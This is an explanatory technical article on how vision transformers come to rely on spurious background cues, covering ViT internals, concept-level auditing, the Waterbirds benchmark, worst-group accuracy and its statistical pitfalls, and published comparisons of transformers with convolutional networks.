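# Spurious cues in vision transformers and concept-level auditing before deployment

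## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what a spurious cue is

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. It uses attention, a mechanism that passes information between any two patches. The design comes from language processing, where the tokens are words or pieces of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, making as few changes as they could. ViTs now work as classifiers on their own and as the image-processing part of larger systems that combine pictures and text.

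Training pushes a ViT to use whatever in the images helps predict the label, which may not be the object itself. If nearly all the ducks in a training set float on ponds, water predicts "duck" almost as well as a bill does. A classifier that relies on water, a spurious cue, will score well on similar images but do badly on ducks on a lawn. To find out whether a model depends on such a cue, an auditor has to know where in the network the cue could be represented and how that representation could affect the output.

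So take one photograph, of a mallard on a pond, and one task, to label the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. (The task is that of Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the mallard among its waterbirds.)

### From pixels to a prediction

The photograph is 384 by 384 pixels. The model divides it into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in a 24 by 24 grid. A few dozen patches might show part of the duck, and the rest show only the pond.

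Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch embedding. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the original paper, this vector also happens to have 768 entries, but in ViT-Large the same patch gives a vector with 1,024.

The model then puts a class token at the front of the sequence, which makes 577 tokens. The class token is a learned vector that is the same for every image, so at this stage it holds no information about the duck. The model adds a position embedding to each token, another learned vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. Before training, the position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Developers often pretrain at 224 pixels, which gives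 only 196 patches, and later move to 384 pixels and interpolate the position embeddings to fit the larger grid.

The tokens now go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention block followed by a small two-layer network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

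Here $z_\ell$ stands for all 577 vectors after layer $\ell$, LN (layer normalisation) rescales each vector, and MSA is multi-head self-attention.

An attention head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the head's width, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of all the values. Each layer of ViT-Base runs 12 heads in parallel, and each head is 64 entries wide. For the class token, one head might put most of its weight on the patches with the bill and another on the patches with the ripples, so the class token would then contain information about both.

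The MLP block applies the same small network to each token separately, so it passes no information between patches. The network expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back to 768 entries. A "neuron" in a ViT usually means one of these hidden units.

The plus signs in the two equations matter a good deal for auditing. A block never replaces a token's vector; it adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the original embedding plus the output of every block so far, and one can take a sum apart again. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the class token after the last of $L$ layers as

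$$[Z^L]_{\mathrm{cls}} = [Z^0]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} [\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} [\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

The vector that each attention layer adds to the class token can be split into one contribution per head and per token. In principle, an auditor can therefore compute what one head in one layer adds to the class token from one image patch that shows a pond.

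That vector needs careful interpretation. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which the paper treats separately. It also counts only direct contributions, so it omits an early block's effect on what later blocks do. By the later layers, a token that started as a patch of pond may contain a good deal of information about the duck, because attention has mixed the tokens in earlier layers.

At the end the classifier uses only the class token, normalised once more into a vector $y$. (It ignores the final state of the other 576 tokens.) A linear layer holds one weight vector per class, and the score of a class is the dot product of its weights with $y$. With two classes, and leaving aside a constant, only the difference counts:

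$$\text{score}_{\text{waterbird}} - \text{score}_{\text{landbird}} = (w_{\text{waterbird}} - w_{\text{landbird}}) \cdot y$$

The decision depends only on how far $y$ extends along one direction. Any image feature that moves $y$ in that direction raises the waterbird score, whether the feature is the bird's bill or a ripple in the water.

### Three ways to put the model to a task

Developers rarely train a ViT from scratch for a task like this. They start from a model already trained on a very large collection of images and adapt it in one of three common ways. For the first two, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the classifier as $f_{v,B}(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is the network up to the final vector, with parameters $B$, and $v$ is the linear layer on top.

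Full fine-tuning updates both $v$ and $B$, while linear probing trains only $v$ and keeps $B$ at its pretrained value.

A linear probe and a fine-tuned model can fit the same training images equally well and still make different predictions on other images. Kumar and colleagues show why in a simplified case where $g_B$ is a matrix. If no training example contains a given input direction, the gradient of the training loss is zero along it. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the features in that direction unchanged, while it changes the features along the directions that the training examples do contain. The top layer adapts to the changed features and fits the unchanged ones badly. A linear probe avoids this distortion but cannot improve the features. The proof covers two-layer linear networks, and a ViT is deep and nonlinear, so for a ViT the argument is only a plausible mechanism.

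Zero-shot classification involves no training on the task. It needs a model that places images and text in one shared space. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder, which can be a ViT, and a text encoder. For a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to unit length) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. To classify the mallard, we encode "A photo of a waterbird." and "A photo of a landbird." and pick the sentence closer to the image. Radford and colleagues point out that this too is a linear classifier, whose weights come from the text encoder.

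An auditor should establish early which of the three classifiers a model uses, because each can learn to link ducks with water in a different way. Fine-tuning on a set full of ducks on ponds can change both the features and the final weights. A linear probe fitted to the same set can only weight features learned in pretraining, though a good pretrained model very likely represents water somewhere in them. A zero-shot classifier does not use the task's training set. If its "waterbird" score depends on water, the dependence comes from the pretraining pairs and from the wording of the prompt, which here contains the word "water". A finding about one of these classifiers therefore does not carry over to another, even when both use the same ViT.

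### Core features, spurious cues and groups

A spurious cue is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is. A core feature belongs to the object itself, like a bird's bill or its webbed feet. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, put the distinction into a formula:

$$x = \rho(z^{\mathrm{inv}}, z^{e})$$

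The function $\rho$ generates the pixels of the image $x$ from invariant features $z^{\mathrm{inv}}$ (webbed feet, the colour of the feathers) and environmental features $z^{e}$ (the pond). The model receives only the pixels, with no labels showing which features produced them. "Invariant" here means the same as "core". *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) assumes that the invariant features have the same joint distribution with the label in every environment, while the distribution of the environmental features can vary.

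Formal definitions of a spurious feature disagree on whether the pond behind a duck counts as one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns the choice of algorithms and not images, calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature gives during training, and adds none at deployment. Read strictly, this excludes the pond if the visible bird already determines the label, because the background then adds no information even in training, though a model may still use it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) requires only that the feature's distribution within a class change between training and test. The pond qualifies if, for example, 95 of every 100 ducks are on water in training and 50 of every 100 at test. That paper concentrates on the case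 where the core features predict the label perfectly but are harder to learn than the spurious ones. An auditor of bird classifiers faces much the same case, because the bird is visible in the picture but the model may have learned to rely on something easier.

Both definitions still require judgement. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found "spurious" used in four senses: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not another. Suppose the model will run on a camera fixed above a pond where the only landbirds are in the trees behind. Water will keep predicting waterbirds there for years, even though it isn't part of the bird. The definition at the start of this subsection uses the first sense. Whether the cue will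 also fail at deployment depends on where the model will be used.

To measure the effect of a cue, researchers sort the images into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for every combination of a label and a value of the spurious cue. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. A mallard on a pond belongs to the group of waterbirds on water. A mallard on a lawn belongs to the group of waterbirds on land, where the background suggests the wrong label. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training images, so a group with few members has little effect on the average.

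Testing by group can reveal a cue only if somebody has already thought of it and labelled every image for it. If the ducks in a collection also tend to come with a photographer's watermark, and nobody has noticed, there is no "duck without watermark" group to test. This is one reason to look inside the model.

### Concepts in the activations

The activations of a ViT are the numbers it computes between image and prediction, such as the vectors in the residual stream and the outputs of the hidden units. In auditing, a concept is a direction or a unit in these activations that responds to something a person can name, such as "forest" or "water". For a direction $d$ and an activation $a$, the response is the dot product $a \cdot d$. If it is large for pictures of ponds and seas and small for everything else, "water" is a fair name for $d$. CLIP encodes text and images in the same space, so one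 can test a name directly. Gandelsman and colleagues do this by taking the dot product of an encoded description and an attention head's contribution to the image's representation.

Many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in the sixteenth block of a vision-language model that responds to circles, squares and the colours pink and red. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic, and it can arise in at least two ways.

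One reason a neuron can respond to several concepts is that the directions representing them don't line up with single neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons and the model represents water along the direction (1, 1) and a bill along (1, −1), the first neuron's activation rises for both, even though the directions are perpendicular and the concepts don't interfere. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to be meaningful because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix connected to it would not change the model's behavior.

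The other is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An activation of 1 along any of them shows up as −½ along each of the other two. If the three features seldom occur together, this interference does little harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives sparsity and some tolerance for interference as the two conditions for superposition. It concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions this way, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. By that reasoning, a feature as common as a water background has a fair chance of having a direction largely to itself, but this is a guess about any particular model until someone checks.

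A neuron with several meanings is not strong evidence of superposition, although *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* treats the one it found that way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a rotation alone is enough to produce such neurons, and that they also occur in models with spare capacity.

Either way, switching off a neuron to remove the concept "water" may also remove part of the concept "bill". Auditors therefore prefer to work with directions in activation space. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) look for these directions with a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This approach still assumes that the concept is a direction. There is good evidence that some concepts are, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites reported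 counterexamples to the claim that all of them are.

A model can represent water without using it to classify the bird, so finding a "water" direction does not by itself reveal a fault. In the final vector $y$, if the water direction is perpendicular to $w_{\text{waterbird}} - w_{\text{landbird}}$, changing the amount of water does not change the decision. Earlier layers allow no such direct check, so one has to alter the concept and observe the prediction. The model's reliance on the concept is how much the prediction changes.

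A concept-level audit aims to find which concepts a model's predictions rely on and to judge whether each is a legitimate reason for the prediction. A bill is a legitimate reason to predict "waterbird", but a pond is not. *Inside the Visual Mind* presents a toolbox for this kind of work on ViTs, motivated by the concern that a model can be highly accurate and still make predictions for the wrong reasons.

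## Measuring the failure with Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To show that a classifier relies on the background, an auditor needs enough images whose background suggests the wrong label to count errors on them. A random test split of an ordinary photo collection contains few, because ducks on lawns are as rare there as in the training images. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to solve this problem. They composed the images themselves, so they could set how often bird and background match in training and still make plenty of mismatched images for testing.

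### Building the images

The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with a species label and a pixel-level outline for every bird. Sagawa and colleagues label seabirds (such as gulls, terns and albatrosses) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and paste it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

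In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds get a water scene and 5% a land scene, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The original paper gives only the number of training images, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists every group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
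|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The totals match the split sizes that Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) give in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*.

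Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a land background predicts the type of bird better than a water background does. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of the training images with a land background, while waterbirds appear in only 85.2% of those with a water background. Ordinary training tends to do worst on waterbirds on land, which contradict the stronger cue and have just 56 training examples.

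A classifier that used nothing but the background would be right on 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images.

### Accuracy in the worst group

For a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images, let $f(x_i)$ be the predicted label of image $x_i$ and $y_i$ the true one. The group's accuracy, and the worst-group accuracy (WGA), are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

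where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model classifies 99% of landbirds on land correctly, 80% of landbirds on water, 55% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by the training mix, because they balanced the test groups artificially:

$$\frac{3498 \times 0.99 + 184 \times 0.80 + 56 \times 0.55 + 1057 \times 0.95}{4795} = 0.969$$

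The model's average accuracy is 96.9%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, is 55%. This group makes up only 1.2% of the training mix, so if the model got every one of these birds wrong and did equally well on the other groups, its average would still be 96.2%.

Real models show the same pattern. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy for landbirds on land and 56.5% for waterbirds on land, for a classifier on the frozen features of a small convolutional network. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, by ordinary training. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but reached 60.0% in the worst group. It had classified the training images perfectly in all four groups, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the failure did not show in its training accuracy.

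Worst-group accuracy takes the minimum over the four groups because nobody knows in advance how often each will occur at deployment. If the groups occur in proportions $q_g$, the accuracy will be $\sum_g q_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$, which cannot be lower than the lowest $\mathrm{Acc}_g$, whatever the proportions. This lower bound holds only while the images inside each group stay like the test images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group, and most of the methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

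Skewed backgrounds don't fully explain a low worst-group score, either. Darbinyan and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the frozen features of a ResNet-50 and got 60.2% accuracy in the worst group. They then fitted the same kind of probe to four fifths of the test set, where the background carries no information about the bird, and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.9%. On these figures, the skewed backgrounds explain about 23 of the 40 points separating the first probe from a perfect score. The other 17 presumably come from hard birds, imperfect features and the shortage of waterbirds in both sets.

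### How large a difference has to be

The worst group is small, so its accuracy is noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, the standard error of the accuracy measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The last column of this table gives the gap between two scores that chance alone would exceed only one time in twenty, if each score came from its own sample of images:

| True accuracy | Images | Standard error (points) | Gap needed (points) |
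|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 133 (validation) | 4.3 | 12.0 |
| 55% | 642 (test) | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 133 (validation) | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 642 (test) | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with a standard error of 1.9 points, which matches the binomial formula for 642 images. Many later papers compare methods whose worst-group accuracies are near 90% and differ by only a point or two. Because of sampling error alone, a gap that small is weak evidence that one method is better.

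An auditor who has both models can compare them more precisely than the table allows, because both classify the same images and many of their errors coincide. Only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. If model A alone is right on 40 of the 642 waterbirds on land and model B alone on 20, the gap is 20/642, or 3.1 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{60}/642$, or 1.2 points. This difference is fairly convincing, though smaller than the gap in the table.

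Retraining adds noise that the sampling error for the test images doesn't include. Darbinyan and colleagues refitted their probe on five resampled versions of the training set, and its worst-group accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Combined with the sampling error, this means that a difference between single runs of two such probes should be about 7 points before it is treated as meaningful. Averaging over several runs reduces the training noise but not the sampling error from the 642 images.

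Taking a minimum also biases the result downwards. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 90%, the lower of their two measured accuracies will average about 89.3% on the test set and 88.5% on the validation set. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) describes this effect for a related quantity, coverage, which is how often a model's set of candidate labels contains the true one. With thresholds set separately for each group, the group that most often ranked worst did so in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups were equally likely to rank worst. The identity of the worst group may therefore be an accident of sampling, so an audit should report all four accuracies with their errors.

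These calculations depend on a balanced validation set, which most developers don't have. A validation set of 1,199 images with the training set's group proportions would hold about 14 waterbirds on land, and the standard error for that group at 55% accuracy would be 13 percentage points.

### The same bird on two backgrounds

Ghosal and colleagues measure reliance on the background more directly. They paste one bird onto a water scene and a land scene, which gives a pair of images $(x_i, \bar{x}_i)$, and check whether the prediction stays the same. Their consistency measure over $N$ pairs is

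$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) = f(\bar{x}_i) \mid f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

The condition after the bar restricts the count to pairs whose first image the model classifies correctly. The measure is then the share of correct predictions that stay correct when the background changes.

Consistency depends on which image comes first. Suppose the example model recognises 950 of 1,000 waterbirds on water and 550 on land, and that it recognises on water every bird it recognises on land. Its consistency is 550/950, or 58%, starting from the water images, and 550/550, or 100%, starting from the land images. An auditor should report both directions. Consistency means little without the group accuracies, because a model that called everything a landbird would also score 100%.

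Ghosal and colleagues used 11,788 pairs, exactly the number of images in the three Waterbirds splits combined. The pairs therefore very likely include birds the models had trained on, which would inflate the result. Using only pairs made from an audit set (held-out labelled images) avoids this problem. Consistency can also disagree with worst-group accuracy. In their results, one small ViT has higher worst-group accuracy than a convolutional network (71.7% against 64.9%) but lower consistency (77.6% against 80.8%).

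Counting changed predictions can miss a cue when a model has several available. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) added eight artificial cues, such as coloured borders and corner patches, to photographs of cats and dogs. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. The trained network depended on them so heavily that its accuracy fell to zero when all eight indicated the wrong class. Yet randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of its predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. A search that counted changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs. A search that measured the change in the margin between the two class scores found all eight in every run, over two or three rounds of testing and retraining. When auditors swap a background, they should record the class scores as well as the predicted label.

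### Faults in the benchmark itself

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), who introduced *MaskTune*, a method for reducing reliance on spurious cues, found that some landbirds in the dataset were mislabelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. A model that correctly classifies one of these birds as a landbird is marked wrong, and a score close to 100% on the uncorrected labels could mean that the model has learned the labelling error.

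CUB also has labelling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used a corrected version and dropped 119 training and 133 test images because they show species outside the dataset's 200. Such an error harms Waterbirds only if either the true species or the labelled one is a waterbird and the other is a landbird, so fewer images would be affected.

Some Places scenes already contain birds before another is pasted in, so an image labeled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such images by hand. Darbinyan and colleagues independently found them when their segmentation tool marked extra birds in the background, and they describe the cases as rare.

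After both corrections, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report 80.8% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in the original paper. This comparison doesn't show that cleaner data accounts for the whole gain of about 20 points, because the later study did not rerun training on the uncorrected images. Ordinary training can give very different results on the same images, as the table in the next subsection shows.

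Because Waterbirds images are composites, a good score is limited evidence of how a model will perform on real photographs. Every background belongs to one of four scene categories, so the benchmark has no beaches, marshes, lawns or car parks. A gull in a bamboo forest is a useful stress test but an unlikely photograph, and a pasted bird may differ from its background in sharpness and lighting, which could help or hinder a model. The 95% link between bird type and background is also a design choice, and it could be weaker or stronger in a real collection. Some newer benchmarks use natural images for these reasons. SpuCo, a software library for experiments on spurious correlations, includes SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of images selected from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to capture such correlations "in the wild".

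Perhaps the most serious limit of Waterbirds for an auditor is that it has only one planted cue, which is already known. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) also tests on Spawrious, a dog-breed benchmark with many-to-many correlations, where several classes share several backgrounds. The paper calls these more complex than the one-to-one correlations in Waterbirds. UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, has two cues in each image, the background and an object that tends to appear with the car. They found that reducing a model's reliance on one cue could increase its reliance on another, and called this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

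Alavi explains the effect with a simplified linear model in which each feature raises or lowers the true class's score by a fixed amount. If the bird counts for 1, the background for 2 and a watermark for 3, a waterbird on land with a waterbird's watermark scores 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and the model classifies it correctly. If the model is then trained to ignore the watermark, the same image scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the model gets it wrong. The cat-and-dog network with eight cues behaved much like this. Removing its reliance on four of them lowered its average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on the groups where only some of the other four cues were misleading. An audit that checks only backgrounds would not detect such a shift.

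Many papers that use Waterbirds also report results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Unlike in Waterbirds, only one class is heavily imbalanced, with women making up 94% of the blond people in training but about half of the dark-haired people. Because the images are real photographs, researchers cannot generate more of the rare group for testing. The test set has 180 blond men, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points for an accuracy near 50%. Ghosal and colleagues use CelebA for a different task, telling gray hair from other hair, so their scores are not comparable with those from the blond-hair task.

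### Why published scores seldom compare

All the scores in this table come from ResNet-50 and ordinary training, with no method for removing the cue:

| Source | What differs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Fine-tuned for one epoch | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard settings, 300 epochs | 60.0% |
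| Sagawa and colleagues | Settings chosen on group-labelled validation images | 63.7% |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | Linear probe on frozen features | 60.2% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected images | 80.8% |

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give another figure for ordinary training of a ResNet-50, 69.1 ± 4.7%, which they took from an earlier paper. A new method's apparent gain can vary by 20 points depending on which of these baselines it is compared with. The choice of solver also matters for a linear probe. Darbinyan and colleagues fit theirs with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the whole training set at each step, and note that stochastic gradient descent can reach drastically different solutions, some with higher worst-group accuracy.

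The choice of settings is a large part of the problem. Sagawa and colleagues choose them by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) reports the same practice. This requires a group label for every validation image, and therefore knowledge of the cue. *Just Train Twice* needs no group labels in training, but its performance still depends on them. On CelebA, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 81.1% when its settings are chosen using group-labelled images and 40.6% when they are not.

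A method may still perform well with few group labels. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cut its labelled validation set to 5% of its full size, which leaves six or seven waterbirds on land, and the Waterbirds score fell only from 89.8% to 86.2%. But its method did better with the full validation set and no group labels than with the smaller labelled sets. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) varied two settings of a method that infers the groups, and worst-group results moved by as much as 7 points either way. Anyone judging an outside audit should ask whether the developer had group labels when choosing the model, and whether the images used to choose it were kept separate from those used for the final score.

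Papers also differ in how they compute average accuracy. The example model's average is 96.9% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy over all test images would be 86.3%, and the unweighted mean of its four groups is 82.3%. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* uses the unweighted mean. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap between the 97.3% average that Sagawa and colleagues report for ordinary training and the 84.1% in Park and colleagues' table.

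The "worst group" is sometimes a set that combines two of the four groups. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) sorts images into two sets by whether the background matches the bird, averages the accuracy of the two classes within each set, and reports the lower average. The example model would get 67.5% on its conflicting images, the mean of 80% and 55%, which is 12.5 points above its accuracy on the waterbirds in that set. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) reports accuracy on a class-balanced split and on an out-of-distribution split, and neither is a minimum over four groups.

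Papers also differ in the images they use. *AIM* (2025) names two common versions. Waterbirds-95% is the standard one. In Waterbirds-100%, every training image has a matching background, so the training set contains no counterexamples. Some papers regenerate the dataset from the published recipe, and *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) warns that its copy may differ slightly from the original because of random seeds.

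In zero-shot classification, worst-group accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Alavi tested CLIP on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. For one CLIP model, worst-group accuracy was 73.6% with prompts that mention species, 46.3% with the plain class names and 32.8% with prompts that describe habitats. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) instructs Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to "Ignore the background for your answer." The result measures how well the model can ignore a cue when told to, so it does not show how the model behaves without that instruction.

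A comparison is safest when the auditor runs both models on the same copy of the images, with the same group definitions and rule for choosing settings, and keeps the individual predictions for a paired test. If only published figures are available, a score for ordinary training from the same paper is a better baseline than one from elsewhere, as long as it comes from that paper's own experiments.

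## How much vision transformers depend on backgrounds, and why

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly. Ordinary training therefore rewards a network for learning the background before it can tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the other 240 images, the background suggests the wrong label. A large network can fit these either by learning what distinguishes the birds or by memorising each image. Both bring the training loss close to zero, but only the first helps the network classify a new photograph of a duck on a lawn.

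### Why the background comes first

Networks use the background even though the bird predicts the label in almost every image. The usual explanation is that they favour features that are simple to learn. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which networks relied on a simple spurious feature even though a more complex one was more informative.

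A small linear model shows how ease of learning and memorisation work together. The label is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird feature equals the label times $a$, where $a$ measures how clearly the network's features separate the two kinds of bird. Training starts with the weights at zero and uses the logistic loss. At first, the background's contribution to the score grows at a rate of ½(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 and the bird's at $a^2/2$, so the background contributes more early on whenever $a^2$ is below 0.9.

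With longer training, gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the smallest weights that classify every training image with the same minimum margin, here set to 1. Suppose each of the $n$ counterexamples also has an accidental feature of size $m$ that no other image shares, so that the model can memorise it with a weight $u$. The model then minimises $w_b^2 + w_o^2 + n u^2$ under two conditions, the first for matching images and the second for counterexamples:

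$$w_b + a w_o = 1, \qquad -w_b + a w_o + m u = 1$$

Here $w_b$ is the weight on the background and $w_o$ the weight on the bird. Write $t = a w_o$ for the bird's share of the margin on a matching image. The solution is

$$t = \frac{C a^2}{C a^2 + 1}, \qquad C = 1 + \frac{4n}{m^2}$$

A new counterexample has no memorised feature, so its score is $t - (1 - t) = 2t - 1$, and the model gets it right only if $C a^2 > 1$. If $a = 0.8$ and $m^2 = 960$, then $t$ is 0.56 with 240 counterexamples, and the model is right by a narrow margin. With 24, $t$ drops to 0.41 and the model gets every new counterexample wrong, although it still fits the whole training set.

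The linear model predicts that more counterexamples should help, as should features that separate the birds more clearly, though a ViT is far more complicated and its features change during fine-tuning.

Experiments support the explanation that models rely on backgrounds because their training sets contain few counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose training subsets, compared random subsets of Waterbirds with subsets of the same size that had a larger share of counterexamples, and reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 52.3% to 63.7%. Ghosal and colleagues instead removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, leaving about five. A convolutional network's performance fell close to chance, and a small ViT's fell less steeply.

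The clearest support for the second prediction comes from networks with no pretraining, which have to learn everything about birds from 4,795 pictures. Ghosal and colleagues trained three ViTs and three convolutional networks this way. All six fitted the training set perfectly but classified fewer than 1% of the images in the worst test group correctly.

The training curves of a small pretrained ViT also suggest that the network learned the background first. The average training loss was near zero after 20 epochs (passes through the training set), but the loss on the counterexamples levelled off only after 40. Average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, while accuracy on the minority images rose until about epoch 50. Rare images might be slow to fit for other reasons, so the curves alone don't prove this order of learning. But they suggest that a developer who stops training when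 average accuracy levels off may stop too early for the worst group.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

Ghosal and colleagues made the first systematic study of ViTs and spurious cues, published as a preprint in 2022 and in a revised journal version in 2023. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds with ordinary training, then measured worst-group accuracy and consistency, the share of correct predictions that stay correct when the background changes. Their main convolutional networks came from the BiT (Big Transfer) family.

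They used two pretraining sets, ImageNet-1k with 1.3 million images and ImageNet-21k with 12.8 million. In the preprint, the ImageNet-1k transformers are DeiT models, which have the same architecture as the ViTs but went through pretraining with different augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops and colour shifts). The preprint gives these results:

| Pretraining set | Model | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
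|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-B/16 | 86.1 | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-S/16 | 21.8 | 46.7% | 74.3% |
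| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 77.8% |
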